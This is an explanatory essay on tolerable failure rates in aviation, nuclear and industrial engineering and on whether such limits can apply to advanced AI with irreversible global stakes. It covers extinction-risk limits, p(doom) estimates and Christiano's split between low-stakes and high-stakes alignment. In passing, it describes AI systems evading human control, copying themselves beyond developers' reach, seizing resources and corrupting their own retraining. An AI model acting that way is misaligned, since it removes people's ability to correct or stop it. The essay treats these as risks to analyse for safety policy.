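# Do tolerable failure rates make sense for advanced AI that could cause irreversible global harm?

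## What is a tolerable failure rate in engineering?

A tolerable failure rate is the largest probability of a given failure that engineers and regulators will accept in a dangerous system. Designers of airliners, reactors and chemical plants assume that no machine is perfectly safe, so they set a limit on how often each kind of accident may happen. They then use calculation, tests and experience to argue that the design stays below that limit. For the worst failures of a large airliner, the limit is about one per billion flight hours.

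That figure is workable partly because, even after a crash that kills hundreds of people, investigators can recover the wreckage and the manufacturer can fix the faulty part across the rest of the fleet. An AI system whose failure would permanently end human control over it could fail in that way only once. Nobody could then investigate the failure, correct the system, or compare the actual failure rate with the promised one. Whether a failure rate can still guide the design of such a system depends on what conditions must hold for setting tolerable failure rates to work.

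"Advanced AI" here means what companies and governments call frontier AI, general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced existing ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several ways such systems could cause large-scale harm. Criminals could use them to attack critical infrastructure, terrorists could use them to acquire biological weapons, and the systems might at some point evade human control and do damage on their own. Most such events would be far less severe than irreversible global harm, which means worldwide damage from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

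### Failure conditions and budgets

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the fuel in a reactor core, and a risk is the chance that the harm happens. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases its whole approach on this distinction in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

Aviation regulators work with a narrower idea, the failure condition: a state of the aircraft, resulting from one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. Losing every cockpit display while flying in cloud is one failure condition, whichever broken parts led to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions into severity classes and gives each class a failure budget, the largest probability of such a failure that a design may have. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aeroplanes,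 has these classes:

| Severity class | Typical effect | Failure budget per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

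Failures with no effect on safety have no budget at all.

Engineers count failures here per flight hour, which is the exposure unit. But some failures can happen only during landing, and dividing their probability by the hours in a ten-hour flight would make them look ten times rarer than they are. For these failures, the FAA uses the probability per flight and treats the flight as if it lasted one hour.

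### Where one in a billion comes from

Early airworthiness codes made little use of probability. Instead, they specified how parts had to be designed. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one rule that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. This approach stopped working in the 1960s, when automatic landing systems and then Concorde introduced so many interconnected systems that nobody could write a rule for each part. Regulators began to set the level of safety required and let designers decide how to achieve it.

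They took the target from the accident record. As the FAA tells the history, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's own systems, so systems as a whole could have one serious accident in ten million hours. A manufacturer could check that total only by analysing every system on the aircraft together, which the regulators found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

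10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of 100 was chosen for convenience. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European regulators' counterpart to the American guidance, assumes it "arbitrarily". Sources also differ on the starting accident rate. Vincent begins from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which makes the target of one in ten million a fourfold improvement on the existing record for systems. With the FAA's starting rate, the target only matches that record.

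Regulators never meant the number to be used alone. The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part is. It does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and it says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because, combined with backup systems and engineering judgment, they have produced acceptable safety in service.

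### Budgets in other industries

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in factories and process plants, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously or is needed more than once a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The allowed rate is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at level 1 and shrinks tenfold with each level, to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4. An emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years, and its reliability matters only when it is needed, so the standard limits its failures per demand instead, to fewer than 1 in 10 at level 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

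Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets thresholds for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a given person living nearby. It regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, the thresholds are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

Most nuclear activities fall between the two lines, in the region that ONR calls tolerable. This means that people put up with the risk for some benefit, on the understanding that the operator controls it and keeps looking for ways to reduce it. The law also requires operators to reduce risk, whatever its level, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk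 it would remove. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. At that factor, an operator would have to buy a measure that averts £1 million of expected harm even if it cost several million pounds.

In Britain, operators of sites with major accident hazards, such as chemical works, must justify their safety measures more thoroughly as the risk rises. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the Health and Safety Executive lets an operator in the lowest risk region rely on up-to-date codes and established good practice. In the middle region, it expects a justification specific to the site. Above the upper limit, the operator must act to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. An operator that meets a numerical limit must therefore still consider what more it could do.

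### How engineers use a budget

Designers divide a failure budget among components using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works back to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would be enough, their probabilities approximately add when they are small. If several failures must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

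Suppose an aircraft loses all its cockpit displays if both display computers fail or if both power supplies fail. The designer gives each pair half of the allowed failure probability, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a one-hour flight. Two independent computers meet that share if each fails with a probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 45,000. Redundancy lets engineers work from rates of that size, which they can measure on a test bench. Showing one in a billion directly would take far more testing than they could do. But the calculation multiplies the two computers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables both computers, violates that assumption.

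The FAA's worked example has seven combinations of failures. In one of them, a component with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of failing during a 2.5-hour flight. That failure is catastrophic only if a hidden fault is already present elsewhere. The hidden fault arises at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, which gives it a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight. All seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the budget. The design still fails because the FAA limits the probability of a hidden fault of this kind to 1 in 1,000, since an aircraft carrying one is a single failure away from disaster. Checking for the fault every 250 hours would bring its probability down to that limit.

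A budget per hour also has to face the number of hours. If a failure has probability p in one exposure, the chance of getting through that exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100 exposures, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. When this chance is small, it is close to n × p. An aircraft type that flies ten million hours in total has about a 1% chance of ever suffering a particular catastrophic failure condition if that condition occurs at the maximum permitted rate. If the aircraft type had 100 such conditions, all at that rate, the chance of at least one accident would be 63%.

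Fleets now fly more hours than they did when regulators chose the figure. Koopman (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls one in a billion a legacy number. If the aim is that no aircraft of a type should ever suffer the failure, Koopman thinks the figure could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive for modern fleets. This is an offhand estimate from someone who works mostly on cars, but the formula supports its direction, because the same failure rate makes at least one failure more likely as flight hours increase.

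### What the method takes for granted

Failure budgets work for aircraft because of several facts about aircraft, and engineers seldom have to mention them.

For a tolerable failure rate to make sense, failures have to be random and independent. Bearings wear out and solder joints crack at random, and service records show how often. The FAA assigns probabilities only to hazards of this sort, which it calls "statistically controllable". Because nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, it deals with design mistakes separately, through reviews and checks that are more rigorous when the possible outcome is more severe. It considers the probability of crew error currently impossible to quantify, and it leaves sabotage out of its definition of external events. ONR similarly makes no numerical estimates for security threats, where an intelligent adversary acts deliberately. The FAA also treats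 a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Analysts must also know what can go wrong and the system's operational profile, which is the distribution of situations it will meet in real use. Much of this is documented for aircraft. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for conditions such as a strong tailwind at landing. There is no accepted figure for flight into icing worse than the aircraft's certification covers, so a manufacturer must either justify one or assume that it will happen. Koopman adds that once the calculated rates become low enough, unanticipated failures are likely to dominate the ones in the analysis.

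A failure rate also requires a definition of failure. The FAA defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer functions as intended, so someone must first write down what the part is intended to do. Complexity alone doesn't prevent this. Software that predicts windshear is complicated, but the FAA can summarize its possible failures as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. People disagree about whether anyone could write such a list for a general-purpose AI system.

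The losses are also bounded. The catastrophic class begins at two deaths and has no upper limit, so the same tolerable failure rate applies to a crash that kills two people and one that kills several hundred. Regulators can accept this because an airliner carries a limited number of passengers. ONR's category of 100 or more deaths also has no upper limit. Neither scale has a separate class for harm to the whole world.

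Finally, engineers learn from accidents. The derivation of 10⁻⁹ began with a count of crashes, and when a novel system lacks data, the FAA accepts extra caution in the design, with follow-up in service to gather the missing data. But even aviation learns less consistently than its reputation suggests. Vincent points out that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions behind a safety assessment stay valid over the life of an aircraft type, and an accident or incident may be what prompts people to re-examine them.

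### Chance and uncertainty

A failure probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, a sound component will occasionally break, and nobody can predict when. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the system, such as doubt about whether the analysis is right.

Suppose a manufacturer calculates a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for some failure condition, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis missed something and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The probability of failure in the next hour is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁷. That is a hundred times the allowed rate of 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Manufacturing the same design more carefully would barely lower the probability.

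If the design contains a mistake, every aircraft of the type has it. Over ten million hours, a fleet with the flawed design would have about a hundred accidents, while a fleet with the sound one would probably have none. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 2%, which combines a 1% chance that the design is flawed, making accidents practically certain, with a further 1% chance of an accident despite a sound design. Putting the average rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour into the formula for repeated exposure wrongly gives 63%, because the formula treats each hour's risk as independent when an undiscovered flaw would affect every hour the fleet flies.

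Regulators have ways to handle this kind of doubt. The FAA asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and to err on the side of safety. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the site is safe in its stated conditions. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) tells inspectors that they may concentrate on the hazard itself where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For frontier AI, nearly all the doubt is of this second kind. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. They advised companies to base decisions mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, and to use limits on risk to help set those thresholds.

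## What failure rate would be tolerable for a global catastrophe?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, puts the tolerable chance of human extinction from AI at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He derives this from the risk people accept from nuclear power, Whitworth reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (December 2025). If people accept a one in ten million chance of a reactor meltdown each year, Russell reasons, the tolerable chance of extinction should be 10 to 100 times smaller.

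Other proposed limits range from a 2% chance in total to a one in 10²² chance per year. The disagreement is mostly about how to value lives and benefits, and very little is about engineering.

### Reactors, asteroids and radioactive waste

Russell gave a second reason in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and again gave a figure near one in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

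Physicists had already argued over this comparison with asteroids. Around 2000, some people worried that RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, might create strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Some people involved in the decision suggested that a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, puts that natural risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year, the same range as Russell's limit. But Kent doubts that one risk can justify another. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids.

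The step from a meltdown to extinction is also open to question. Russell divides the limit for a meltdown by 10 to 100 to get a limit for extinction. But extinction would kill eight billion people, a million times as many as a meltdown that killed 8,000. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same would mean dividing the meltdown limit by a million, which gives 10⁻¹³ a year.

Kent does scale by deaths, starting from British rules on the disposal of radioactive waste. Those rules in effect rule out a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. The world had six billion people in 2003, roughly a billion times as many, so the matching limit for killing everyone is 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then adds the people who would never be born. With ten billion people alive at any time, lives of 100 years and a billion more habitable years on Earth, extinction would prevent

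10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is ten million times the number alive now, and it lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

Kent concedes that counting future lives is controversial. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is wary of judging risks by expected deaths at all. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström takes seriously. But decision theorists still dispute how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses, so Häggström won't declare such a risk forbidden on the calculation alone. Häggström also regards the argument about future generations as an impractical detour when everyone now alive is at risk.

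### Compton's three in a million

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton had decided that work should stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower.

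There are good reasons to doubt the story. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) points out that many of Compton's quotes in the interview repeat passages of his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, thought that Buck had misunderstood. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," Bethe said. The physicists' report found that a burning region of air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Kent notes that the report contains no probability from which anyone could have derived three in a million. When Kent asked in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up. Yet Compton seems never to have corrected Buck. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and believed that a risk of about this size was on the border of what was acceptable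 in the war against Germany.

If so, the figure is the risk one scientist would tolerate for a single test in wartime. It is less lax than it looks beside Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, because a one-off risk of three in a million equals the risk from 300 years at that limit.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, has asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. The 2025 news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's figure as one in three million, nine times stricter than the figure in Buck's article.

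### An industrial risk matrix

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer applies methods from oil refining to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has long warned about superintelligence, published the essay, which gives only its author's views.

Refineries sort their hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Engineers round each probability to the nearest power of ten and usually state it per year. The grid shows which hazards the company can accept, which it must fix on a schedule, and which require it to shut the plant. The engineer says the highest risk that well-run American companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, similar to an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. People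 sometimes accept far more risk. NASA's threshold for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, but the astronauts know the risk and volunteer.

The engineer then adds extinction to the grid, using the median probability from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. The resulting point lies far outside any ordinary matrix, at about 10,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer writes that a risk like that would immediately halt operations in a mature industry.

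The essay acknowledges problems with this comparison. The survey figure covers a whole field over an unstated period, while a matrix covers one project in one year. The comparison also ignores the benefits of AI. And the matrix has no limit for extinction, so the engineer has to use Compton's. Scaling the refinery's tolerance by the number of deaths would give about 10⁻¹⁴ a year, close to Kent's first figure.

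The engineer's most useful point is the distinction between inherent risk, which exists if nobody tries to reduce it, and residual risk, which remains after safety measures. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the two measures together would reduce the risk to 1 in 20,000 at best, still about 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

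### What people in the field estimate

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, usually within this century. The newest estimates come from September 2026, when the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew wide attention to the subject. Axios collected several of them in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, updated April 2026) lists other estimates.

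| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Axios, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction caused by AI | Axios, September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios, from a 2025 interview |
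| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | 10% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Whitworth, December 2025 |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | Growiec and Prettner, March 2026 figure |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% | P(doom) | Growiec and Prettner, April 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% | P(doom) | Growiec and Prettner, April 2026 |

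These estimates are totals, so they have to be converted to yearly rates to compare them with Russell's limit. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times the looser end of Russell's range. The superforecasters' 0.38% over 75 years is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 5,000 times too high. LeCun's 0.01%, which he gives only as an upper bound, would still be more than 100 times too high if spread over the same period. So people who disagree strongly about the danger could still agree that nobody has shown it to be as low as Russell asks.

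### Budgets for Mars samples, nuclear weapons and colliders

Engineers have occasionally had to set an acceptable probability for an accident that could be worldwide or irreversible. One example is bringing rock back from Mars. If the rock contains microbes, a leak could release them on Earth, and nobody could recall them. In 2012, a European Science Foundation study group advised that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle larger than 0.01 micrometres should be below one in a million.

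This limit applies to the leak, not to the harm that might follow, so it can be used without knowing how likely it is that Mars has life or that Martian life would be dangerous here. Nobody can estimate either likelihood. Engineers can analyse a leak with fault trees, because it requires seals to break or a capsule to rupture. They can also eliminate some causes of failure entirely. For example, NASA designers proposed a return capsule strong enough to hit the ground at terminal velocity without a parachute, so that containment would not depend on one opening.

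Since 1968, the United States has set numerical limits on the chance that one of its nuclear weapons explodes by accident. Before a weapon receives the signals that arm it, that chance must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. One such explosion could destroy a city, and if a government mistook it for an attack, the damage could spread much further.

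Weapon designers relied on physical barriers whose behaviour they could predict, because they couldn't crash a million bombs to demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate. A "strong link" is a switch that blocks the firing circuit unless it receives a signal pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that the circuit needs and that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong link can withstand. In a fire, the weapon should therefore become inoperable before the strong link fails. The argument for the one-in-a-million figure depends on the weak link failing first, and is supported by tests of the parts.

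Nobody set a tolerable risk for colliders beforehand. Physicists instead looked for natural events that resemble the experiments. Cosmic rays, for example, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the late formation of the Earth to argue that natural events of this kind destroy a given planet less than once in a billion years. They assumed that nature produces such collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

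In the first version of one of the earlier assessments for RHIC, physicists described an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew the remark after criticism from Kent, who argued that people should agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

The collider argument can't be used for AI, which has no natural equivalent that has existed for billions of years. The other two cases suggest setting the failure budget for an event that comes before the catastrophe and that engineers can define, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. This would help only if engineers could build a barrier against that event and predict how the barrier would fail.

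### From a yearly limit to a single action

A yearly limit says little to a designer until it is divided among the things the system does. Suppose that AI systems worldwide take 10¹² consequential actions a year, meaning actions that could in principle contribute to a catastrophe. A billion users who each prompted about three such actions a day would produce that many. Taking the looser end of Russell's range and giving each action an equal share,

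10⁻⁸ per year ÷ 10¹² actions per year = 10⁻²⁰ per action.

The airliner budget of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is a hundred billion times larger.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of actions, which is only a guess. If one action in a million could contribute to a global catastrophe, the tolerable failure rate for each of those is 10⁻¹⁴. Restricting what AI systems can do therefore loosens the requirement on each action that could still contribute to one. The division also treats actions as independent, but a flaw in a widely used model would affect all its actions together, as a design flaw affects a whole fleet of aircraft. In that case, the requirement should limit the chance that the flaw exists, not set a rate of 10⁻²⁰ per action.

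Setting a tolerable risk for a larger unit of exposure, such as a model release, creates a different problem because the risk accumulates across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would not be a good enough reason to halt AI development, and calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If OpenAI could accept 2% for one release, it could accept 2% for the next, and so could its competitors. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of survival would be below 50%. Aaronson's figure is for AI development as a whole, so each release could carry only a small part of that risk.

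### How risk accumulates over time

The same arithmetic applies to years. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At any constant rate *m* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is close to e^(−*mt*), which shrinks towards zero as time passes. The expected time until the catastrophe is 1/*m*, or 100 years at 1%. At one in 100 million a year, it is 100 million years, long enough that most people would not worry, though a catastrophe is still certain eventually if the rate never changes.

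One of the groups of physicists that assessed RHIC calculated that ten years of operation had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of destroying the Earth, and wrongly concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1. As Kent pointed out, the bound is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. If the risk in each ten-year period were equal to the bound, the probability would be about 63%.

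For humanity to have a real chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk must fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of surviving forever is about 86%. If the risk in year *t* is instead 1/(100 + *t*), it also starts at 1% but falls too slowly. The chance of surviving to year *t* is then 100/(100 + *t*), which is 50% after a century and 10% after nine centuries, and approaches zero over time.

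Growiec and Prettner describe one way the rate might rise instead. In their model, an AI system that manages the economy causes side effects that grow with consumption. If its goals are fixed before anyone notices the danger, the system never spends anything on reducing the risk, and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

Risk compounds only when the danger recurs each year. If there is a 10% chance that a training method has a hidden flaw, that chance stays about 10% however long people use the method. Estimates such as Hubinger's mix the two kinds of risk, so it would be wrong to extend an estimate of 1% a year over a century and conclude that its author expects extinction.

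### Is any number above zero acceptable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no failure rate would be tolerable for a superintelligent system. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he argued that security engineers can aim to reduce the number of successful attacks because a hacked company can recover and pay compensation, whereas a superintelligent system might cause a global catastrophe by failing once, so it must never fail. Yampolskiy considers this impossible and puts p(doom) close to 100%. At a conference in December 2025, he compared controlling such systems to building a "perpetual safety device" that would have to cover every model any company ever made, according to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025).

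Russell sometimes comes close to this position. In the interview with Whitworth, he compared advanced AI to a plane that takes off with all of humanity aboard and never lands. He said it has to work perfectly forever without a trial flight. In his view, people should not board it unless they are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job, which is a stricter standard than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per year.

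A requirement of zero risk, taken literally, would forbid almost everything. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some chance, probably more than 10⁻³⁰, of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Nobody would have reason to object to a new AI model with a risk of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström therefore accepts a limit somewhere above that level, but far below the current risk, which he estimates to be in double-digit percentages. Yampolskiy's argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that a limit has to cover all systems for all time and that the permitted rate for any one of them must be extremely small.

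Going without AI has downsides too. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because humanity faces other dangers that advanced AI might help to avert. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tries to work out how much risk faster growth would justify. An article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, describes a case in which AI brings extraordinary growth along with a 1% yearly chance of ending the world. Under a common assumption about how people value consumption, they would accept 40 years of this, which means a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in return for 50 times as much consumption.

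Growiec and Prettner show how much depends on that assumption. They imagine a planner who chooses between two futures. Without transformative AI, the economy grows at 1.75% a year and has a total value W₀. With it, growth is 30% and the value is W₁, but there is a probability *p* that everyone dies at once, which has a value of zero. The planner is indifferent when

(1 − *p*) × W₁ = W₀, so the largest tolerable risk is *p* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

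The tolerable chance of extinction depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, the value in Jones's example. At 1.5 the tolerable chance falls to 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 1 in 90,000. Above 1, the value of consumption has an upper limit. People who are already fairly rich are close to it, so even enormous growth would add little compared with what extinction would take away. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most of the estimates they cite support. But they warn that the people who decide whether to deploy such a system may be much less averse to risk than the public.

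Both calculations compare building transformative AI with never building it, but society would lose less by delaying it. At a 3% discount rate, postponing the benefits by ten years loses roughly a quarter of their value, although people who die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured lose far more. If waiting ten years would greatly reduce the chance of extinction, a planner might reject a risk today that they would accept if the only alternative were never to build the system.

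An average over everyone's welfare also doesn't account for who agreed to the gamble. Häggström considers applying the medical rule of informed consent but concludes that it fits badly, because giving each person a veto would block any project that affects many people. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but no election has yet met those conditions.

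### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the danger is too vague to assess. Risk analysts usually multiply a hazard's probability by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that thing is. Flood risk assessors can define all three. For extinction, the exposure is clear enough, but Benthall says the hazard is given only as "AI", a word that covers many different technologies.

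The published estimates give this objection some support. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether good goals later go wrong and can't be corrected. Someone who answers 50% to all four gets a p(doom) of 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives a takeover only a 30% chance, can get 20%. These two people would want very different policies even though their totals are nearly the same. Even one person's figure can vary widely. Hinton's is 10–20% in one list and 50% in another.

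Asked in testimony for a reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, Russell said this was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most developers usually decide what is acceptable by testing what a model can do, without stating a level of risk.

But a limit can be useful even when nobody can estimate the risk accurately, because it determines who has to prove what. A developer required to show that its risk is below 10⁻⁸ a year fails if it can't produce a credible estimate. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) reports Russell as saying that AI companies argue against a limit on risk because they don't know how to comply with one. Russell replies that nobody would accept this argument from the builders of nuclear power stations. The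 mathematician Timothy Gowers is also deeply unsure how likely extinction is, and treats the uncertainty as a reason for more people to work on the question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he points out that lowering the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

Suppose a developer does produce a number, and it is reassuringly small. As with a calculated failure rate for an aircraft, the chance that the analysis is wrong may matter more than the number itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave this a general form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the catastrophe, then

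P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A risk estimate of 10⁻⁹ applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk also depends on how often such arguments are wrong, whether through a mistaken theory, a poor model or an arithmetic error. Suppose the yearly risk would be 1% if the safety argument for an AI system were flawed. The chance of a flaw would then have to be less than one in a million to keep the total yearly risk below one in 100 million.

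Expert arguments are not that reliable. The first published assessment of RHIC was wrong about what its own numbers meant. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about six megatons of TNT. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Their colleagues had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but before the first nuclear test, the record of such calculations alone could not have justified anything like 99.9999% confidence in that result.

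This difficulty affects low estimates far more than high ones. If someone argues that the risk is 10%, and there is an even chance that the argument is worthless and the risk is zero, the estimate only falls to 5%. But an argument that the risk is 10⁻⁹ can become worthless if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. A second argument helps, like a backup computer, only if it fails independently of the first. Kent found that the arguments about RHIC did not meet this condition. The evidence from the Moon's survival was supposed to check the theory, but interpreting it required some of the same theory.

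## When is good average behaviour enough?

A shop might accept an AI system that mishandles one refund request in a thousand, because each mistake costs little and the shop can correct the system before many more occur. A one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently ending human control is different, because nobody could correct anything afterwards. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this difference to divide alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, into two parts.

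One part is alignment in low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't do serious harm before people correct the system. Only average-case performance matters there, meaning how well the system does over many typical decisions. The other part is handling catastrophes in high-stakes settings, where one or a few decisions can do unacceptable harm. Worst-case performance, meaning how badly the system can do on any single input, matters there too.

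Low stakes is a demanding condition. It requires that all the world's AI systems together can't quickly seize resources from people or corrupt their own retraining. If they try, developers must be able to collect data and retrain them until they stop, before any damage becomes irreversible.

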